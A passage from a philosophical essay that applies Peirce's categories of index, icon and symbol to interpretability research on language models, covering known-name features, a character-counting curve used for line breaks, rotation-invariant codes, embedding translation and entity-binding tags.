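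Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system that learns only from text has no access to what the text is about. In their story, as Williams retells it, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it breaks the cable and starts answering one of the islanders, and its answers are sensible enough to pass for the other islander's. When the islander mentions coconuts, the octopus has no way to connect the signal with the fruit, because it has never encountered one. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus doesn't understand the messages, and that the same is true of a language model.

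Williams credits an anonymous reviewer with the objection that the octopus does have an indirect connection to coconuts. The model's internal states covary with the word "coconut", and the word covaries with coconuts near the person who writes it. Williams answers that people often use words when the things they stand for are not present, since they write about what is absent, past, future, possible, false, abstract or fictional.

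Suppose an islander sends 2,000 messages, half of which contain the word "coconut". The islander has a coconut within reach when sending 100 of the messages with the word and 50 of those without it. A feature that detects the word perfectly then carries one bit of information about whether a message contains the word, but only 0.007 bits about whether a coconut is within reach.

The reply is stronger if the object is what coconuts are like rather than whether one is nearby. People write that coconuts are hard and grow on palms because they are and they do, and even novelists usually describe them accurately. Peirce allowed for such a connection when he wrote that real camels affect the word "camel" through what people know about them. But he said the same of "phoenix". If a bird that never existed can really affect a word through descriptions of it, this kind of effect cannot show that a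 model has any contact with real things.

Peirce also did not think that this "slight effect" gives a word its meaning. He contrasted such indirect effects with a telephone bell, which the caller makes ring in a "direct and simple" manner. The token "coconut" sets off an activation within a few layers of computation, much as the caller rings the bell. The fruit affects that activation only indirectly, through everything that made English speakers use the word as they do. The octopus has excellent indices of telegraph signals, but I don't think the indirect chain makes them indices of coconuts in any sense Peirce would have found useful, although it does answer the claim that coconuts have no influence on the octopus.

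### When light does the work

The causal chain is shorter for a model that takes photographs as input than for one that takes text, because no writer has to choose a word. Light from a dog reaches the camera, the camera records an image, and the network computes its activations from the image. Peirce wrote that a photograph is an index and "highly informative" because it is known to be "the effect of the radiations from the object".

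Williams's answer to the reviewer is much weaker for photographs. People can write about a future or imaginary dog, but a photograph can only show a dog that was in front of the camera, even if that dog has since died. The photograph is therefore an index of that dog, and the activation it causes has the same limit.

Light can link an image network's dog feature to a real dog, but only if the input is a photograph. The network also accepts cartoons and AI-generated images of dogs, and the feature may well respond to those too, even though no dog had to be present when they were made. A drawn dog is connected to real dogs through what someone knows about them, as the word "dog" is. A photograph of a toy dog is an index of the toy, so if the dog feature fires on it, its response seems mistaken even though light from the object reached the camera.

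### Features for known names

A detective can be wrong about what made a bullet hole, but the hole itself, as an index, cannot be mistaken. Yet researchers talk about features as if they could be mistaken, and one of the best-studied examples concerns whether a model recognises a name.

Ferrando and colleagues asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They dropped the cases in between. Using sparse autoencoders, they found one feature that is active mostly on known names and another that is active mostly on unknown ones, across all four types. For example, "Michael Jordan" activates the first feature, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activates the second. They also tested 283 titles of songs released after the models'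 training data ended, and found that the unknown-name feature was more active on these and the known-name feature less active.

Steering showed that the features affect the model's behavior. On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the unknown-name feature made the smaller model decline to answer almost every time. Adding the known-name feature reduced its refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player. Random features added at the same strength served as the comparison.

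Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. Their evidence suggests that a group of "can't answer" features comes on by default when a user asks a question. If the subject is familiar, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress that group, and the model answers. It gives basketball as the answer when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it apologises and replies that it can't find a record of him. When the researchers activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a sport seemingly at random.

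The researchers then looked at a mistake the model makes without intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave the title of a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study, it said it could not confidently name one. On the Karpathy question, several of the known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The features seem to have activated because the name was familiar, and to have switched off the refusal even though the model did not have the answer.

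Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge limits to this evidence. They found the features in a more interpretable replacement for parts of the model, then checked their account by intervening on the original. Their interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activations to have interesting effects. Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question was apparently not enough to make the model refuse, which is unexpected given their account. So the mechanism is probably real but incomplete, and the Karpathy example is a single case.

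### Whatever sets it off

Whether the known-answer features made a mistake about Karpathy depends on what they stand for.

| Proposed object | Verdict on the Karpathy activation |
|---|---|
| The name is familiar | Correct |
| The model knows the answer to this question | Wrong |
| Whatever activates the feature | Correct by definition |

"Familiar name" and "known answer" are both reasonable labels for these features, but they don't always fit the same cases. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* reports that a model's familiarity with a name is separate from how reliable its facts about the name are. If the features activate on a name that the model recognizes but has wrong facts about, a researcher who labels them "familiar name" will say that they worked properly and that later layers misused them, while one who labels them "known answer" will say that they misfired.

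The third label comes from taking Peirce's definition literally. If a feature is an index of whatever really affects it, then the cause of each activation is its object, and no activation is ever wrong. The same problem arises with the horse that someone takes for a dog in poor light, and mutual information makes it worse. In the invented counts for the French feature, the 40 false alarms could all be English recipes full of words like "sauté" and "julienne", and the 20 misses could all be French price lists. Labelled "French", the feature would then make 60 mistakes and carry 0.44 bits. Labelled "French, apart from price lists, or an English recipe", it would make none and carry 0.76 bits, the most that a feature active on 22 percent of passages can carry. A researcher who always chose the object with the highest mutual information would end up with a list of everything that activates the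 feature, and could never find an error.

Counting only strong activations doesn't solve the problem, even though stray causes often produce weak ones. The known-entity features were weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan, but suppressing them still changed the answer. An account that ignored weak activations would therefore leave out an error that the model makes. Counting only the causes that operated during training doesn't help either, because training text presumably contained many familiar names alongside facts that the model never learned.

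Another approach uses a standard from outside the feature. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) applies one to a model's output, counting it as a failure if it includes any claim that a person could not have got from reliable sources. The Karpathy answer is wrong by that standard whatever the features stand for, but the standard doesn't determine which feature, if any, was mistaken. The best-known proposal for internal states comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and so can fail to perform that function.

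Peirce's own writings suggest that the error lies instead with whoever interprets the sign. He held that indices assert nothing, and that an index translated into words would be more like "Look out!" than a statement. But he also classed the weathercock among the signs that give information, and he said that signs of this type are either true or false. Suppose a weathercock rusts in place pointing west. The wind no longer affects it, so by Peirce's definition it is no longer an index of the wind and can't be a false one. A farmer who sees it and expects a west wind wrongly takes it to be connected with the wind. Peirce says something similar about propositions. Whoever interprets a proposition takes it to be really affected by what it is about, and if it is false, there is no such connection.

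On this reading, the Karpathy activation was an accurate index of a familiar name. Later parts of the network responded as if a known answer had caused it, and that response was the mistake. I find this more convincing than saying the feature misfired, partly because it predicts where a repair would work. If a model responded to familiar names by checking whether it had the requested fact, the same activation wouldn't cause a mistake. But this reading also means that an index can be wrong only through its interpretant, so the causal connection that makes it an index doesn't explain error.

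### This passage, or French in general

Peirce wrote that indices "refer to individuals", by which he meant single units, single collections of units or single continua. Elsewhere he was stricter, requiring both a genuine index and its object to be existing individuals. Researchers nearly always give features general labels, such as "French", "dogs" or "known entities". On Peirce's account, symbols rather than indices refer to kinds of things.

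A single activation fits Peirce's requirement for an index fairly well. When a French passage activates a feature for French, the object can be the French in that particular passage, which is an individual fact. The feature's direction is a type with many instances, and Peirce had a class for types whose every instance is really affected by its object. His example was a street cry, a seller's call advertising goods. The cry is a general type, but each time someone hears it, its tone and tune identify the particular seller.

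The French feature doesn't identify anything in this way. Its activation is the same for two passages that are French to the same degree, so you can't tell from its value which passage produced it. The network keeps track of that by computing a separate activation at each position in the text. The position works most like an index because it picks out a particular place in the text, while the feature's direction supplies only the general description "French". Interpretability researchers rarely label the position.

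Under Peirce's broader wording, the direction could still be an index of the French text in the training data, because that text is a single collection. But researchers don't mean this when they call something a French feature.

Features for individual people look like a better match, but the match is imperfect when they respond to a name that several people share. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a group of features related to the basketball player Michael Jordan responds to his name and activates the known-entity features. Other people have that name, including a well-known professor of machine learning. If a sentence about the professor activates the player's features, the player contributed to that activation only by making the name so familiar.

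## Feature sets that are icon and index at once

A photograph is both an icon and an index, because it looks like its scene and light from the scene produced that likeness. Peirce contrasted photographs with the guess that zebras are obstinate, which is based on their resemblance to donkeys. The animals' likeness presumably has a physical cause too, in shared ancestry, but the likeness is the only evidence he allows for that ancestry. With a photograph, we know independently how the likeness came about.

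When features track an amount, the causal connection that makes them indices also makes them resemble what they track. Researchers can learn how a feature's resemblance arose by changing a text and observing how the activations change.

### How a detector comes to resemble what it detects

Suppose a feature's activation rises steadily with the share of a passage that is in French. Passages that are 20, 50 and 80 percent French might produce activations of 0.4, 1 and 1.6. Ranking the passages by activation also ranks them by how much French they contain. The causal connection is enough to create this structural correspondence.

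The correspondence can also be much coarser. Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020), in *Structural and indicator representations*, imagine a scale whose spring stretches by one centimetre for each whole gram and ignores fractions. Loads of 1.2 and 1.8 grams give the same length, but a longer spring always means a heavier load. A second spring stretches only once every two grams, a third every four, and so on. The last stretches only once, at 100 kilograms, so it is an on/off detector. No step in the series removes the resemblance to weight, so Nirshberg and Shapiro conclude that detectors are a limiting case of structural representations.

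Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, makes the same point with a car's dashboard, where the oil light is as much a measuring instrument as the fuel gauge but has fewer states. Morgan also argues the converse, that a useful likeness needs a causal connection. Most organisms have an internal clock that matches the length of the day, and daylight keeps it in step. The Somalian cavefish has evolved in darkness for millions of years, and its clock, which now has a period of 47 hours, represents nothing outside the fish. Morgan concludes that "receptors just are structural representations" and accepts that structural representations seem to be a kind of Peircean icon. If both claims are right, icon and index coincide in any detector that a system uses to guide its behaviour.

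I think the argument from springs works, but the resemblance left at the end of the series is nearly trivial. Two states have only two possible orders, so a random labelling is right half the time. With ten states, it is right once in 3,628,800 times. A match in the shuffled-label test for an icon would therefore be strong evidence with ten states but almost none with two.

### Whether anything uses the order

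Other philosophers keep the distinction because a system can have ordered states without using their order. Nirshberg and Shapiro describe an example from Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, a thermostat whose metal strip takes a different shape at each temperature, but in a scrambled order. Its shape at 33 degrees is closer to its shape at 17 than to its shape at 34. The thermostat still works if its wiring gives the right response to each shape, so its success doesn't depend on a likeness between the shapes and the temperatures.

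Nirshberg and Shapiro reply that the scrambled shapes do have the right order, which becomes visible with the proper "key". They compare the shapes to a four-by-four grid of brain cells in which four active cells form a square. If the cells were in a single row, the pattern would no longer look square, but it would still represent a square to a process that treats each cell as having a position in the grid. The argument is convincing for the cells because the process uses their grid positions. But the thermostat's wiring handles each shape separately, so only an observer needs the key. Newman's objection was that an observer who can choose any key will find any order.

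The two sides disagree less about sets of detectors. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. The philosopher Nicholas Shea imagines matching the calls to how high up each predator usually is. Since the monkeys don't use this match, Shea concludes that the calls together are not a structural representation. Nirshberg and Shapiro agree about the set and claim only that each individual call is a structural representation.

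Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, applies the stricter standard to AI. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, argues that structural representations are just analog ones, such as thermometers. Mallory replies that an orderly set of states can be useful even if nothing computes with the order, because a little noise then causes only a small error, but that structural representation requires an operation that acts on the relations among the states. Mallory finds such operations in a transformer's attention heads, the units that determine how much information each token takes from earlier ones. A head scores pairs of tokens with dot products, so its output depends directly on how their activations relate to each other.

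### Counting characters to the end of a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives a detailed example of attention heads that use such relations. It examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. In one case, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding a space and "tin" would make 46, which fits, but a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the model should start a new line. The model receives only tokens, which don't show how many characters they contain, so it has to count the characters, work out the limit from earlier lines and estimate the length of the next word.

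The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and the model predicted the line breaks reliably by the third line. Using a tool similar to a sparse autoencoder, they found ten features that track the number of characters so far in the line. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges overlap, so two features are active for most character counts, and the ranges get wider as the count grows. The researchers compare the features to place cells in animal brains.

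They then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95 percent of the variation among the 150 averages, which lay in order along a twisting curve. The ten features alone reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks. A linear probe also predicted the count, explaining 98.5 percent of its variation, so a researcher who saw only this result might have thought the counts lay along a straight line.

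Two interventions showed that the model uses this part of its activations:

- **Removing it.** When the researchers set these dimensions to zero, the model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break, and changed little elsewhere.
- **Changing the count.** In the "aluminum" example, they subtracted the average activation for the true count, 42, and added the average for another count. The model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly, even when they changed only the six dimensions.

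These experiments show that position on the curve matters, but the model might be using each position only as a label, as with the ring of weekdays. Stronger evidence comes from how the model compares the count with the line width.

### Turning one curve to meet another

The line-break token encodes the length of the line it ends, and these widths lie on their own curve. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate the width curve and the curve of character counts relative to each other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads then give most weight to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full.

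A simplified version needs only two circles. Place the counts 2 degrees apart on a slow circle and 6 degrees apart on a fast one, and place the widths in the same way. A head that looks for 8 remaining characters turns every count forward by 8 steps, which is 16 degrees on the slow circle and 48 on the fast one. A count of 42 then lands exactly on a width of 50. The cosine of the angle between a turned count and the width measures how well they match. For a width of 50, the results are:

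| Count | Characters left | Turned by 8, slow circle only | Turned by 8, average of both circles | Turned by 15, average of both circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| 35 | 15 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 42 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 49 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.49 |

The slow circle alone barely separates a line with 30 characters left from one with 8, and adding the fast circle fixes this. But the head that turns by 8 still gives 0.86 for both 1 and 15 characters left. A second head that turns by 15 can separate them. Similarly, one head alone in the real model could not separate 5 characters left from 17, but three heads with different offsets together cover the whole range.

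In the real model, the best match between a count and a width is only about 0.25 before the head's weights act on them. Afterwards it is close to 1, and each count best matches a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

The method works for any line width, because the turn that matches 42 with 50 also matches 72 with 80. But it works only if the counts are in order and fairly evenly spaced. If they were scrambled around the circles, no single turn would match every count with the width 8 characters larger. A model that gave each of the 150 counts its own direction at right angles to the rest could store the pairs one by one, as the scrambled thermostat's wiring does, but six dimensions are too few for that. The method therefore depends partly on the order of the counts, which makes the curve a better example of an icon than the ring of months.

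A similar layout helps the model decide whether to break the line. Late in the model, the number of characters left and the length of the next word vary along directions nearly at right angles, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a boundary derived from average activations predicted line breaks with a score of 0.91, where guessing would score 0.5.

### Disturbing the cause and the layout separately

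The curve is also an index, since the characters in the line determine the activation's position on it. Gurnee and colleagues interfered with this connection by inserting "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code, into the "aluminum" example without changing the length of the line. Heads that normally attend to the previous line break then also attended to the "@@", and the model no longer predicted a break as it should. The researchers then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most only moderately affected the probability of a break, which was originally 0.79, but a few, mostly pairs common in code, reduced it sharply. The pairs that drew the most attention away from the previous line break also tended to reduce the probability most.

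This resembles a smudge on a camera lens. A viewer can still read the photograph's layout, but the smudge, as well as the scene, has affected the image.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, changed the layout instead. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to bring its activations for character counts closer to an ideal helix, without training it on where to break lines. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task.

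This suggests that a better likeness makes the model more accurate, but in a second experiment a better likeness alone had little effect. The same kind of training on number circles raised the model's accuracy on questions about months from 36.3 to 73.3 percent. When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved circles into the original model, its accuracy rose to just 37.3 percent. Most of the gain must therefore have depended on changes outside the circles, and the same could be true of the gain in line breaking.

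### One feature or the whole curve

Taken alone, the feature for 35 to 55 characters looks like an index. It is active when the line has about that many characters, but its strength does not increase steadily with the count. If it peaks at 45, a medium activation could mean about 40 or about 50. The feature for 45 to 65 characters distinguishes the two, because it is active at 50 but not at 40. Similarly, a single grain of a photograph records the light from one point but does not resemble anything in particular.

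A researcher who examines features one at a time can miss the icon they form together. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found features with similar hill-shaped responses in other models, and reports that automatic labels often missed their role in counting. Grouping features that point in similar directions, as Engels and colleagues did to find the weekday ring, may not be enough either. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds that correlations between feature directions need not reveal the curve that the features cover. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for neighbouring counts point in similar directions. As the counts get further apart, the directions become partly opposite, then similar again.

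Peirce called it "a nice problem to say to what class a given sign belongs", because all the circumstances matter. For these features, the class depends most on what reads them. A probe that looks up the count from the activation needs only a distinct position for each count, so it uses the features as indices. The attention head also needs the order of the positions, so it uses the set as an icon.

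An experiment could separate the two uses by randomly reassigning the 150 counts to positions on the curve, then retraining only the reader, whether that is the probe or the head. The probe could recover by learning the new assignments, but the head almost certainly could not, because no single rotation would line up the scrambled counts with the widths.

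## Symbols: arbitrary codes, convention and learned habit

The likeness between Claude 3.5 Haiku's character counts and their curve depends on the order of the points, not on where the curve lies among the model's activations. Similarly, the toy layer stores French along (0.8, 0.6), but many other directions would have worked. Words, Peirce's standard example of symbols, are arbitrary in the same way. A learned code therefore looks like a symbol, unless symbols require more than an arbitrary vehicle and a trained response to it.

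### Rotating the writer and the reader together

Suppose one layer writes French along *v* = (0.8, 0.6), and the next layer measures French by taking the dot product with a reading direction *w*, also (0.8, 0.6). If the text is French with strength 1, the reading is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.

Now let Q be a rotation by 90 degrees, which turns (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*). The writing direction becomes (−0.6, 0.8). If the reading direction stays where it was, the reading is 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, and the next layer detects no French. If the reading direction turns as well, the reading is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 again. The same holds for any rotation in any number of dimensions:

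(Q*w*)·(Q*v*) = *w*ᵀQᵀQ*v* = *w*·*v*

The middle step works because Qᵀ, the transpose of a rotation matrix, undoes the rotation.

The vector (−0.6, 0.8) stands for dogs in the original toy layer and for French in the rotated one, where (−0.8, −0.6) stands for dogs. As long as we rotate every reader the same way, both versions give the same readings for every text.

Whole transformers have this freedom. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models with four-bit numbers, relies on a theorem showing that engineers can rotate the activations passing between a transformer's blocks, adjust the weights to match, and get exactly the same output. Most transformers rescale activations before each block. One common method, RMSNorm, divides by a measure of the activation's length, which rotation doesn't change. Another, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the entries, which singles out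 the direction where all entries are equal, so engineers have to rewrite that step before they can rotate the model.

Nonlinear units seem to be a bigger obstacle. A ReLU turns (2, −1) into (2, 0). Rotate (2, −1) by 90 degrees first and it becomes (1, 2), which the ReLU leaves alone, so rotating back gives (2, −1) instead of (2, 0). *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) shows why this doesn't prevent the rotation. A block multiplies its input by one table of weights, applies the nonlinear function σ, and multiplies by a second table. If the input arrives rotated, the first table can undo the rotation and the second can restore it:

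(Q W_out) σ((W_in Qᵀ)(Q*x*)) = Q W_out σ(W_in *x*)

The function σ receives the same numbers as before. The code is less arbitrary at the neurons inside the block where σ acts, because they can be reordered but not rotated. Ten neurons have 3,628,800 possible orders, and all of them work equally well if the weights on both sides are reordered to match.

### Training does not treat all codes alike

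Training can be more likely to produce one code than another that works equally well. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) compares ways of adjusting a network's weights, all of which use the gradient, the list of rates at which the error changes with each weight. Plain gradient descent moves the weights directly against the gradient, so a rotated copy of a network takes rotated steps and computes the same thing as the original throughout training. Adam, a widely used alternative, gives each weight its own step size.

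On its first step, Adam moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about the same amount. If the gradient is (0.8, 0.6), the step is along (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates so that the same gradient lies along the first axis, the step is along (1, 0). In the old coordinates, that is (0.8, 0.6). Rotating the coordinates therefore changes the direction in which the network moves, even though the problem is the same.

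Singh tested this on attention heads. A head takes the dot product of a query vector and a key vector, and applying the same rotation to both leaves the result unchanged. Singh trained copies of a transformer that initially differed only by such rotations. The copies remained indistinguishable under gradient descent, but they diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training their combined query and key weights differed by 56 percent.

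If training favours some axes over others, separately trained models might partly agree on them. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, looked for such agreement in 12 models. They ran 627 sentences through pairs of models, matched each neuron in one model with the most strongly correlated neuron in the other, and checked the matches on held-out sentences. The average correlation was 0.27. When they randomly rotated one model's activations, the average fell to 0.25, and the correlation dropped in all 12 pairs.

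The advantage of the original axes over rotated ones is small but consistent, and most of it comes from training. In five sizes of the Pythia model, it averaged 0.003 before training, which could be chance, and 0.014 at the end. The best rotation de Varda and colleagues found gave much better matches than the original axes, so most of what the models share does not lie along individual neurons. Still, a learned code is a little less arbitrary than the algebra suggests, perhaps in the way that sounds that are easier to pronounce turn up in more languages.

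### Translating between separately trained models

A rotation moves the ring of weekdays without changing its shape, but linear readers can also be adjusted to compensate for changes that do alter shapes. Suppose the toy layer doubles the first entry of everything it writes, and the next layer halves the first entry of each of its reading directions. The French feature is now along (1.6, 0.6), and its reading direction is (0.4, 0.6), so the reading is still 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The dogs feature is now along (−1.2, 0.8), and its reading is also unchanged, but the two features are no longer at right angles. Normalisation limits this freedom in a real transformer, because stretching an activation changes its length, but the algebra of linear readers doesn't guarantee that two networks with the same abilities will have similar angles between their features.

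Work on embedding models suggests that the relations between their vectors are nonetheless much alike from model to model. An embedding model turns a passage into a single vector, so that software can find passages with similar meanings. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator between pairs of these models using only one collection of vectors from each, made from different texts.

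As a simplified example, suppose model A has clusters of passages about cooking, gardening and tax. Cooking and gardening have a similarity of 0.6, gardening and tax 0.2, and cooking and tax 0.1. Model B has three unlabelled clusters, with similarities of 0.58 between the first and second, 0.22 between the second and third, and 0.12 between the first and third. The only assignment that fits well is cooking for the first cluster, gardening for the second and tax for the third. The method depends on the similarities being uneven. If the seven days of the week formed a perfect ring, 14 assignments would fit equally well.

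Jha and colleagues tested their translator on batches of 8,192 passages it hadn't seen. They checked whether the vector nearest to each translated vector in the other model came from the same passage. It did 82 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the pair of models. Without translation, the match rate between models built on different base networks was about 0 percent. Models that had all started from the network BERT mostly matched without translation, so coordinates can be inherited, much as related languages share words.

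The translator was less reliable on other material. Its accuracy ranged from 1 to 100 percent on medical records, and from 0 to 72 percent for translations to or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images. Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) then got comparable or better results with a much simpler method. The method groups each model's vectors into clusters, matches the clusters by their similarities, as in the cooking example, and fits a map that is close to a rotation. No map of that kind would have worked if the relations among the vectors had differed greatly between the models.

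Something similar holds inside small language models. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a sparse autoencoder was trained on one copy of Pythia-70m and tested on others that had the same design but different random starting points. It reconstructed most of their internal activations worse than a constant guess would. After a single fitted rotation, it accounted for 85 to 99 percent of the variation. The rotations looked random, though the slight preference for certain axes that de Varda and colleagues found may be too weak to show up in McCann's tests. Individual features matched less well, and even after rotation their activations in two copies had average correlations of only 0.25 to 0.44.

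Researchers still disagree about how much of the layout is shared between models. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared vision models with language models and found that larger ones increasingly agree on which items are related, both among close neighbours and in a tree linking all the items, but agree much less on the distances. In a reply that ranks the criteria for such agreement, Shi and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the shared links in those trees join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the evidence from neighbours. Embedding models are also a favourable case for finding a shared layout, because their developers train them to place passages with similar meanings close together.

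A single direction in a network is almost as arbitrary as the letter *x* in an equation, but the relations among many directions are not. Any argument that features are symbols because their codes are arbitrary therefore applies only to individual directions, not to a ring or a curve taken as a whole.

### Lewis and convention

English words are arbitrary because they are conventional. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis analysed what that involves. Roughly, a regularity such as driving on the left is a convention in some population if:

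- almost everyone conforms to it;
- almost everyone expects the others to conform;
- almost everyone prefers to conform provided the others do;
- there is an alternative, such as driving on the right, that they would prefer to follow if the others followed it;
- all of this is common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

Lewis extended this account to meaning with signalling games. One of his examples is the story of Paul Revere, who waited for a sexton to hang lanterns in a church tower, one if the British were coming by land and two if by sea. Suppose the two routes are equally likely, and both men score 1 if Revere warns people about the right route and 0 otherwise. Their average scores are:

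| Sexton's rule | Revere takes one lantern as land, two as sea | Revere takes one as sea, two as land | Revere ignores the lanterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for land, two for sea | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One for sea, two for land | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Same signal every time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The game has two perfect solutions. If both men swap the signals, they move to the other solution and still score 1, but if only one of them swaps, they score 0. Similarly, rotating the toy layer's writing and reading directions together preserves its performance, while rotating only the writing direction lowers it. The layer has a circle of solutions instead of two.

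A learned code meets some of Lewis's conditions for a convention. The layers behave regularly, and they could have used a different code. Changing one layer alone increases the network's errors, which parallels the preference for conforming. But layers have no expectations of each other and no common knowledge, so they can't adjust to a change as people can. A British driver who arrives in France starts driving on the right that day because the other drivers do. If a researcher rotates the reading layer, the writing layer keeps using the old code until further training changes it.

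### Skyrms and signals without expectations

The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that signalling doesn't need expectations. In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996) and *Signals* (2010), he studied how players who know nothing about each other can reach one of Lewis's solutions through evolution or trial and error.

In one version, the sexton has an urn for each route, and each urn starts with one ball marked "one lantern" and one marked "two lanterns". Revere has an urn for each signal, and each starts with one ball for each warning. Both draw at random from the urn that fits the situation. If the warning is right, each returns the ball and adds another like it. Suppose the British come by land, the sexton draws "one lantern", and Revere draws "land". The next time they come by land, the sexton will hang one lantern with probability 2/3, and Revere will take one lantern to mean land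 with probability 2/3. When the routes are equally likely, the players converge with probability 1 on one of the two perfect solutions, and early luck strongly influences which one.

Layers trained together are much more like these players than Lewis's. Each update to the writing layer depends on the reading layer's current weights, because the error reaches the writing layer through the reading layer. If the reading layer already responds slightly to (0.8, 0.6), and a stronger French signal would reduce the error, training pushes the writing direction for French towards (0.8, 0.6). The reading direction moves towards the writing direction for the same reason. Chance at the start of training, and to some extent the choice of optimiser, determines which direction they settle on. The artificial agents that settled on a different code in each training run are another example.

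Skyrms uses the word "convention" for the outcome of such a process, so a learned code is conventional in his sense, but not by Lewis's definition, because no mutual expectations sustain it.

### Habit and its cost

For Peirce, a symbol requires a habit but not an agreement. A trained layer's response to a direction fits his definition of a habit in that it is learned and it is general, because it applies to every future activation along that direction.

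The main objection is that Peirce required a mind. In 1903 he wrote that a sign must have some interpretant that is "a cognition of a mind", but he used the wider term representamen for anything that stands for an object to an interpretant of any kind. For example, a sunflower would be a representamen of the sun, without a mind, if merely turning towards the sun made it able to produce another sunflower that turned in the same way and had the same power. Peirce thought such cases might not exist. Yet he once defined a symbol, without mentioning a mind, as a representamen that consists in "being a rule that will determine its Interpretant".

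Peirce wrote that a sunflower would represent the sun if, by turning toward it, the flower became able to reproduce another sunflower that turned the same way and had the same reproductive power. A network comes closer to this than most machines do, because the response to an activation that represents French is usually another activation, which a later layer may also treat as representing French. The chain is short, but it often ends in words that a person reads.

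A code that neither resembles its object nor rests on agreement can still be a symbol in Peirce's broad sense, as long as the response of a trained layer counts as an interpretant. But by that standard every feature a network uses is a symbol, including the weekday ring, the character counts and the known-name features, because later layers respond to all of them through trained weights. Calling a feature a symbol then doesn't distinguish it from any other feature.

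Researchers on classical AI faced a similar problem. *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues, 2021) cites David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau's complaint that the word "symbol" becomes useless if it covers anything that designates something.

Peirce defines a symbol as something that is a sign "merely or mainly" because someone uses it as one. Read strictly, this definition excludes the French feature, because French text activates it regardless of what later layers do with it. A symbol in the strict sense would be a feature that little besides habit connects to its object. Researchers have found features that seem to fit, because they work as tags that a model can attach to almost anything.

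### Tags for who goes with what

Suppose a text reads "Ann loves pie and Ben loves jam." To answer "Who loves jam?", a model has to keep track of which name goes with which food, and a feature for "jam" can't help with that. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that models in the Pythia and LLaMA families add a matching tag to each member of a pair. In simplified form:

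activation for "Ann" = Ann + tag 1, activation for "pie" = pie + tag 1

activation for "Ben" = Ben + tag 2, activation for "jam" = jam + tag 2

To answer the question, the model finds the name whose tag matches the tag on "jam". Feng and Steinhardt checked this by adding and subtracting vectors. Subtracting tag 1 from "Ann" and adding tag 2, and doing the reverse for "Ben", makes the model answer as though Ann loved jam. Swapping the tags on the foods as well restores the original answer. The sexton and Revere could likewise have swapped the meanings of their lantern signals, provided they both did it.

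The tags are not completely arbitrary, though. They have a layout, and the model has more trouble distinguishing tags that are closer together. Models also don't rely on a single retrieval method, as Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger found across nine models and ten tasks in *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025). With short lists, the models mostly retrieve a name by its position, such as "the second pair". With longer lists, this method becomes unreliable for pairs in the middle, and the models supplement it with two others. One retrieves the name that goes with the word "jam", and the other uses a pointer directly to the name. A simple model that combines all three methods matched the language models' next-word predictions about 95 percent of the time.

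A tag for the second pair depends on where the pair comes in the text, so the tag has a real connection to its object. If the tags also preserve the order of the list, they form a rough diagram of it. The tags are therefore partly indices and perhaps partly an icon, although they looked like the purest symbols.

### Abstract variables and the letters A, B and C

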